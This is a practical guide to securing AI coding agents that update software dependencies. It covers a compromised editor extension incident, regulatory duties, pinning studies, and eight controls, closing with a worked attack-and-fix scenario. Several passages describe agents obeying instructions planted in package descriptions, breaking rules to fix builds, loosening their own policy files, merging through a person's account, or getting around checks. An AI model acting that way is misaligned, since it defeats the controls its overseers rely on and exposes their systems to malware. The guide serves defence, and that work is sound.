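People tend to make advance approvals too broad. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python` or `node`. Either program can run arbitrary code, so such a rule approves nearly everything. Claude Code's automatic mode now ignores rules that broad. A dependency rule that permits "all updates from trusted publishers" has the same flaw, because it would also permit a hijacked release of a trusted publisher's software.

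Other rules do less than intended. One repository that Tanaka and colleagues examined had `default: 4` in its cooldown settings, where Dependabot expected `default-days: 4`, so Dependabot ignored the setting and delayed no updates. Before letting an agent rely on a rule, a team should test it on updates the rule should reject, including some from past attacks.

The rule also needs an owner and an expiry date. Otherwise an old rule will go on approving updates after its assumptions have failed.

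### When the agent's own tools need updating

In October 2026, attackers distributed a tampered version of a coding agent through the extension marketplace of Cursor, a popular code editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to a supplier, Fireworks. The attackers used the key to copy records of past agent sessions. A few contained credentials, which the attackers used to get into other systems and find more credentials.

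On October 29, attackers placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly on the cache, the server that delivers extensions to users. Anthropic hadn't published those copies. They were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and at most 5,000 users may have received one.

According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension collected details about the machine and tried to open a permanent back door through SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. On most machines the last step failed because it needed administrator rights. But the extension still added the attackers' login key and installed scripts that ran automatically, so uninstalling the extension wasn't enough. The first notice named only version 2.1.313, and Cursor later added 2.1.312. Anyone who had checked only for 2.1.313 could have wrongly concluded that their machine was clean.

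An update like this fails nearly all of the five tests. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) points out that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user. It can therefore reach the user's files immediately. Undoing the damage means cleaning or rebuilding the machine and replacing credentials. Once the malicious extension is running, the agent that would have to notice the problem is itself compromised.

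A cooldown might not have helped, because the attackers replaced files on the delivery server. A tool that looked up the release date of version 2.1.312 elsewhere might have accepted it as old enough, although the file was new. Even if the wait had started at the time of the attack, VS Code's default of two hours would have left users exposed for about nine more hours, while a one-day wait would have covered the whole period. It would have been better to compare each file with the one on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Cursor says that Open VSX never had the malware, so the malicious copies couldn't have matched anything there.

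A person can't examine every update to these tools either. Claude Code went from version 2.1.205 in mid-July to 2.1.313 in late October, which suggests roughly one release a day. Staying on an old version isn't safe, because agents have security holes too. A reasonable compromise is for a person to approve the source of updates and the rule for installing them, while a separate program that the agent can't change installs them. That program compares each file with a second source, waits a day unless a confirmed fix is urgent, and starts with a few machines. A person should still approve any update that asks for new permissions.

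### Duties that stay with a responsible party

Some organizations have to keep a person or an institution in charge, whatever the results of the five tests. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and places most of its duties on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name. ReversingLabs notes that the reporting duties in Article 14 of the Act are now in force. Under the text adopted in 2024, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product, including one that comes from a dependency, has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification.

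Most of the Act's other duties apply from December 2027 under that text. Manufacturers will have to take due care when choosing outside components, keep a list of at least the product's top-level dependencies, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. The Act doesn't require a person to approve each update, so an agent can do much of this work. But the manufacturer remains responsible for what the agent does, and needs records that explain the agent's choices.

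The 24-hour deadline is a good reason for an agent to alert someone whenever it installs a fix for a security hole that attackers are exploiting. If it reads about attacks at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, patches the product and tells nobody until Monday, the deadline may have passed. An ordinary website like the Express example usually falls outside the Act, unless it is part of a product, as when a company's smart lock needs the website's server to work.

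The Act excludes medical devices covered by the EU's medical-device regulations. Under those regulations, a change that could affect the safety of a higher-risk device may need approval from a notified body, an independent organization that certifies such products. In the United States, makers of connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of software components and a plan for patching. The plan must provide for regular updates, and for faster ones when a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risks.

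US quality rules also require a manufacturer to review, verify and approve design changes before putting them into effect. For an infusion pump, an agent could find the fixed library, build the new version, run the tests and draft the records. Someone with authority in the company's quality system then has to approve the change, because passing software tests doesn't show that the pump still gives the right dose. A hospital's agent shouldn't replace a library inside the pump, since the hospital can't do the manufacturer's safety checks. The agent can disconnect the pump from the network while waiting for the fix, if the staff agree this is safe for patients.

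The FDA can also approve some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA is then approving a rule instead of each update, and an agent could do much of the work within the rule's limits.

Private audit standards are more flexible. Manji's company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which customers often demand as evidence that a supplier protects their data. Under SOC 2, a company should authorize, test and approve its changes, but Manji notes that the standard doesn't require two people to review them. A company could therefore use a written merge rule and a log of each check as evidence, if its auditor accepts that. It should also disclose which approvals came from agents, because an auditor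 who sees an approval from the technical lead's account will assume that the lead gave it.

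## Enforcing the limits on an agent

A merge rule is unreliable if the agent can ignore it. Many teams keep their rules in an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session, with lines such as "never install a release less than three days old". The task, error messages and text from outsiders also influence what the agent does. It will usually comply with the rule, but it may lose track of it in a long session, violate it to fix a broken build, or follow an instruction that an attacker planted in a package description.

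A real limit on an agent holds whatever the model writes. A team can test a rule by imagining that an attacker is typing the agent's commands. The attacker would ignore the instruction file, but couldn't download a release that the company's registry blocks, or merge a change from an account without permission to merge.

Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that knows the rules wastes less time on blocked actions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that telling agents to add Rust packages only with the command `cargo add` could have prevented the outdated Rust versions in their tests. They also warn that an agent may ignore the instruction.

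### Eight controls, in order of setup

Package managers already support lockfiles, blocking install scripts and setting a minimum release age, so a team can set up those limits in an afternoon, but the others need more work.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lockfile with hashes | Versions that change between builds, and files that someone altered after locking | A release that was already malicious when the agent locked it | Two builds of the same code contain different packages |
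| 2. Install scripts off | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when the program starts | The list of permitted scripts has an entry that nobody approved |
| 3. Minimum age, in the package manager and the company's registry | Hijacked releases that other people expose within days | Old lookalikes, and malware that outlasts the wait | A release was too young when it arrived, and no exception is on record |
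| 4. Checks on manifest edits and install commands | Invented, unapproved or vulnerable packages | Files and commands that the check can't interpret | A new manifest entry has no matching record in the check's log |
| 5. Isolated installs without credentials | Theft of passwords and tokens while the agent tries out a release | Malware that stays inactive until the service runs it | The test machine tries to contact an unknown address |
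| 6. Separate accounts for proposing and merging | An agent approving its own change | A person who approves without looking | One agent had access to both accounts behind a merge |
| 7. Protected policy files | An agent loosening its own rules | Settings in files that nobody thought to protect | A policy file differs from the approved copy |
| 8. Logs | Nothing directly, but they show which machines a bad release reached | Downloads that bypass the company's registry | A project contains a package that the registry never served |

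### Lockfiles and the evidence on pinning

A lockfile needs to record hashes as well as exact versions. PyPI warns that the common Python command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so its output can't be used to detect an altered file. Some tools now require hashes, and according to Nesbitt, pnpm rejects lockfile entries without one.

Some teams also pin exact versions in the manifest, hoping to keep out malicious releases. Three studies suggest that this does little good if nobody keeps the pins up to date.

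In *Pinning Is Futile*, He and colleagues copied the manifests of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories, pinned every direct dependency in the copies, and resolved the originals and the copies at five dates over a year. Pinned projects had 27% more vulnerable dependencies on average (2.70 against 2.13) and 47% more outdated direct ones (8.78 against 5.96). Pinning hardly changed the number of dependencies that could still update automatically (428 against 432), because most of them are transitive. In large projects it can even raise this number, because when a pinned version conflicts with what another package requires, npm installs both versions, each with its own dependencies.

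The simulation assumes nobody updates a pinned version all year, so it overstates the downside of pinning for a team whose agent proposes updates every week. It also counts opportunities for an attack rather than actual attacks. The researchers advise application developers to commit a lockfile, as 44% of the GitHub repositories did.

*Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies* (Rahman, Marley and colleagues, 2025) examined 163,207 real packages on npm, PyPI and Cargo. It divided each package's history into intervals and checked whether the package was using a vulnerable version of a dependency while a fix was available. On npm, pinned entries made up 30% of dependency declarations but 38% of this vulnerable time. On PyPI, they made up 29% of declarations and 66% of the vulnerable time. Cargo showed the opposite pattern, but Rust developers rarely pin.

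The researchers also modeled how long dependencies of the top 1,000 packages on each registry took to become vulnerable. Dependencies specified with ranges that accept minor and patch releases, like npm's caret, stayed free of vulnerabilities longest. This doesn't prove that pinning makes dependencies vulnerable sooner, since developers who pin may maintain their packages differently. Such ranges don't deliver a fix to users on other major versions when maintainers fix only one, which happened in 1,553 packages. Rahman and colleagues recommend using a range in the manifest together with a lockfile.

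Java's Maven pins by default, so it shows what happens when pinning is the norm. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) examined 244,819 projects that directly used one of the 500 most popular libraries, as of May 2023. Of these, 61% published a release with at least one outdated library, although a newer compatible version existed. The median delay was 370 days.

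The researchers then compared the old and new versions in 46,365 possible upgrades. About 9.9% of the upgrades would have reduced the number of known vulnerabilities, 2.9% would have increased it, and the rest would have made no difference. Upgrading was therefore more than three times as likely to help as to harm, though the comparison leaves out malicious releases. Because most upgrades would not have changed the number of known vulnerabilities, the results also support waiting a few days before a routine update.

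For most applications, the best arrangement is a range in the manifest, exact versions and hashes in the lockfile, and an agent that regularly updates the lockfile with releases that are old enough. People who pin versions tend to neglect these updates, so the agent does them instead.

### Blocking install scripts and very new releases

Before turning off install scripts, a team should find out which packages need them. GitHub explains that `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending` lists everything npm 12 would block, including packages that compile code during installation without declaring a script. A person can then approve the few that are necessary.

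Attackers have other ways to run code. Jurković describes a second LiteLLM attack, on October 21, 2026, in which the malware was in a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so it ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The release was available for 1 hour 43 minutes, so a minimum release age of one day would have blocked it.

The minimum age is easy to set wrongly because the tools use different units. In Datadog Security Labs' examples, a week is `7` in npm, `10080` in pnpm and `"7d"` in Yarn. Someone who copies npm's `7` into pnpm's settings gets a wait of seven minutes.

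A setting on the agent's machine is also easy to bypass. PyPI's guide shows how to skip pip's wait by adding one option to the command. A company's registry should therefore enforce the wait too. Jurković chose this approach because a project's setting doesn't reach a colleague's laptop or a forgotten build file. Jurković's server leaves npm and PyPI releases that are too new out of the version list and refuses to serve them even if a lockfile lists them. But it applies no wait to Java and Go packages, and Docker images don't pass through it, so a team should test each type of package separately.

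When two tools apply different waits to new releases, builds can fail. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* (2026) describes pull requests in which Dependabot, while updating one package, had locked a transitive dependency that was only hours old. pnpm, which waits 24 hours by default, refused to install it. The error is annoying but safe, and it shows that the check works. The danger is that someone will set the wait to zero to make the error go away.

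A cooldown can also fail less visibly when Dependabot groups many packages into one pull request. According to Classmethod, once one package in the group has passed the cooldown, the others can be included however new they are. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm rechecks the age of every lockfile entry before downloading anything, according to release notes reproduced in flipdot's *chore(deps): update pnpm to v11*. This check prevents the problem for teams that use it.

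### Checking what the agent writes and runs

The hook described earlier, YUL, inspects manifest edits and install commands before they take effect. A team can use the same method to enforce its own rule, such as requiring the newest release that meets a minimum age.

A hook works only if it can parse what the agent writes. Some older Python projects list their dependencies in `setup.py`, which is itself a program. In one of Sharma and colleagues' runs, the agent added a package there with a line of Python that YUL couldn't interpret without running it. They recommend formats with a fixed structure, such as `pyproject.toml`. A hook that watches only install commands can also miss a dependency that the agent types straight into the manifest. Bagmar and Saraf's hook has this gap, though it caught 10 of their 11 attacks.

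A hook protects only the sessions that load it, so the build server should repeat the check on every pull request. Settings on a developer's laptop don't affect the server's check.

### Isolating installations and separating accounts

When an agent runs a new release to test it, malware in the release can steal credentials. The team can run the installation and tests on a temporary machine that holds no credentials and can reach only the company's registry. The agent runs outside this machine because it needs credentials to reach its model and open pull requests. It receives the test results, and the team then deletes the machine. Sharma and colleagues cite research on models that escape from containers, so a separate virtual machine is safer than a container on a developer's laptop.

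The agent's account should be able to open pull requests but not approve or merge them. A simple program with its own account merges a change when the fixed checks pass or a person has approved it. The program doesn't read release notes, so their text can't influence what it merges. The separation fails if the agent can also use a person's account, as happened at Bashi AI.

### Protecting the policy files

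An agent that can edit the minimum age or the list of trusted publishers can remove its own limits. The simplest protection is to keep these settings in a separate repository that the agent can read but not change.

The npm manifest is harder to protect because it contains both the dependency list, which an agent has to edit, and the list of permitted install scripts, which it shouldn't edit. A check on the build server can allow changes to the dependency list but require a person's approval for changes to the script list and the `overrides` field.

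Editor and agent settings also need protection because some can start programs. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm that affected 121 repositories in 2026. In one repository, the worm added six files in a commit titled "chore: update dependencies [skip ci]", which looks like routine maintenance. Five were small settings files that started the sixth, a credential stealer. Some such settings run a command when a developer opens the folder or starts an agent session, usually after a single prompt asking whether to trust the project.

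The agent should also have no access to the logs. Jurković's server links every download to a person, a service or a group of build machines. Adding a line to the server's blocklist blocks an exact version, including any copy the server has already stored.

### A hijacked release on Monday and an urgent fix on Tuesday

Suppose the example web service uses version 3.4.1 of swiftcall, an invented HTTP library, to show previews of links that customers post. The team has all eight controls in place, with a minimum age of three days.

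| Time | What happens | Which control acts | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | An attacker with a maintainer's stolen account publishes 3.4.2 as a patch | The company's registry hides it because it is too new | Nobody |
| 09:30 | An agent working on another bug reads that 3.4.2 is "urgent" and tries to install it | The check on install commands blocks it, and the registry would have refused it too | Nobody |
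| 12:10 | npm removes 3.4.2 after a security company reports it | None | Nobody |
| 12:15 | A program reads the malware advisory | It blocks 3.4.2 and searches the logs, which show no downloads | Nobody, but the on-call engineer gets a notice |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The maintainers publish 3.4.3 from a new account and say that attackers are exploiting a hole in every earlier 3.x release | The registry hides 3.4.3 because it is too new | Nobody |
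| 14:05 | The agent requests an exception | The exception program refuses, because only the publisher has confirmed the hole | The on-call engineer, within 15 minutes |
| 14:20 | The engineer hasn't answered | A program turns off link previews, the only feature that exposes the hole | A second engineer |
| 15:10 | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalog | The advisory is now confirmed, but the origin check fails because the account is new | The second engineer |
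| 15:40 | The engineer confirms the new account with a maintainer, using contact details from before the attack | The engineer approves an exception for 3.4.3 | Nobody |
| 16:00 | 3.4.3 passes the original tests on an isolated machine | The merging account merges the update | Nobody |
| 16:30 | After a trial on 1% of requests, every server runs 3.4.3 and link previews return | Staged release | The second engineer, who looks for signs of a break-in |

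Both releases were new and came with a claim of urgency. The minimum-age rule rightly blocked Monday's release, but it would have wrongly delayed Tuesday's fix by three days. Confirmation from CISA distinguished the two cases without anyone having to judge the release notes.

If the fix had come from the usual account, the exception program could have approved it at 15:10 without asking anyone, and the service would have been safe to restore half an hour sooner. But a fix from an unfamiliar account is much more likely than usual to be malicious the day after a hijacking, so a person's check was worth the delay.

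When nobody answers, the system should do something that the team can undo. Turning off link previews annoys customers for a few hours, but installing a malicious release could expose every password on the server. If neither engineer had answered all night, previews would have stayed off while the system called the next person on the list. If a service can't work without the vulnerable feature, its owners should decide in advance whether the system will respond to silence by taking the service offline or by installing a fix that has passed only some of the checks.

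For flaws as heavily attacked as the ones in PHP, even fifteen minutes can be too long to wait, so the program should turn the feature off first and then call the engineer.

### Granting and ending an emergency exception

*How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates*, from codenote, describes installing an urgent fix by exempting only React and three related packages from the minimum release age. Switching off the minimum for everything is the quickest way to install such a fix, but the article warns that someone may forget to switch it back on, and that other packages may update to brand-new releases in the meantime.

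An exemption by package name is still too broad. According to pnpm, a project that exempts webpack this way will always install the latest webpack, regardless of its age. If the team had exempted swiftcall by name on Tuesday and the attacker had published another release that evening, the service could have installed it.

As a short-term workaround, Classmethod suggests exempting caniuse-lite, a database of browser features, because it changes almost daily and seems an unlikely target. Waiting up to two days for the build to pass is safer, because a hijacked release could contain any code, and the package would become a more attractive target if many projects exempted it.

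A good exception covers one exact version, identified by its hash. The agent may request it, but only the exception program or an authorized person can grant it. For Tuesday's fix, the record would contain:

- the package, the version and the hash
- a link to the advisory, and CISA's listing as the independent confirmation
- the failed origin check, and how the engineer resolved it
- the engineer's name and the time of approval
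- the end of the exception, Friday at 14:00

On Friday at 14:00, version 3.4.3 will be three days old and will no longer need an exception. If the exception ended sooner, a registry like Jurković's would block 3.4.3 again and new builds would fail. The exception ends automatically, so nobody has to remember to restore a setting. The team should cancel it early if anyone reports the release as malicious.

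Someone other than the approver should read the record the next working day. This review is most useful for exceptions that a tired engineer granted at night.

### What to review each month

Five measures show whether the controls work and whether the waiting period is right:

| Measure | How to count it | What calls for a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Age of installed versions | Days since a newer, compatible release became old enough to install | Packages that stay behind for more than two of the agent's update cycles |
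| Time to install verified fixes | Hours from the fix's release until every server runs it, including fixes still waiting | Any exploited hole that stayed open longer than the team's deadline |
| Exceptions used | Number granted, with the reason and the approver | Exceptions for convenience, or any that didn't end on time |
| Blocked installs | Number refused, divided into too new, nonexistent and unapproved | A sudden rise, or none at all |
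| Rollbacks | Share of updates that the team reversed, by type of update | Several rollbacks of updates that met the same merge rule |

The second measure should include fixes that the team hasn't installed yet, because leaving them out makes a slow team look fast. The slowest case also deserves more attention than the average. One exposed server that took three weeks to patch is a bigger problem than ten internal tools that took three days each.

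Most blocked installs are probably normal releases, so a large number of them isn't evidence that the controls prevented attacks. But zero is suspicious in a busy company, because the check may have stopped working or the agents may have found a way around it. Once a month, the team can test this by having an agent request a harmless release published that day. If the request succeeds, or the log has no record of the refusal, the check or the logging isn't working. Repeated requests for the same nonexistent package are also worth reporting, since an attacker could register the name.

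Rollbacks are too rare to judge from one month. A team whose agent merges 170 updates a year handles about 14 a month, so even if 2% of them need a rollback, most months will have none. The team should look at the past year before changing the merge rule, unless a single failure was serious. It also shouldn't compare the agent's rollback rate directly with people's, because people handle the harder updates under the merge rule.
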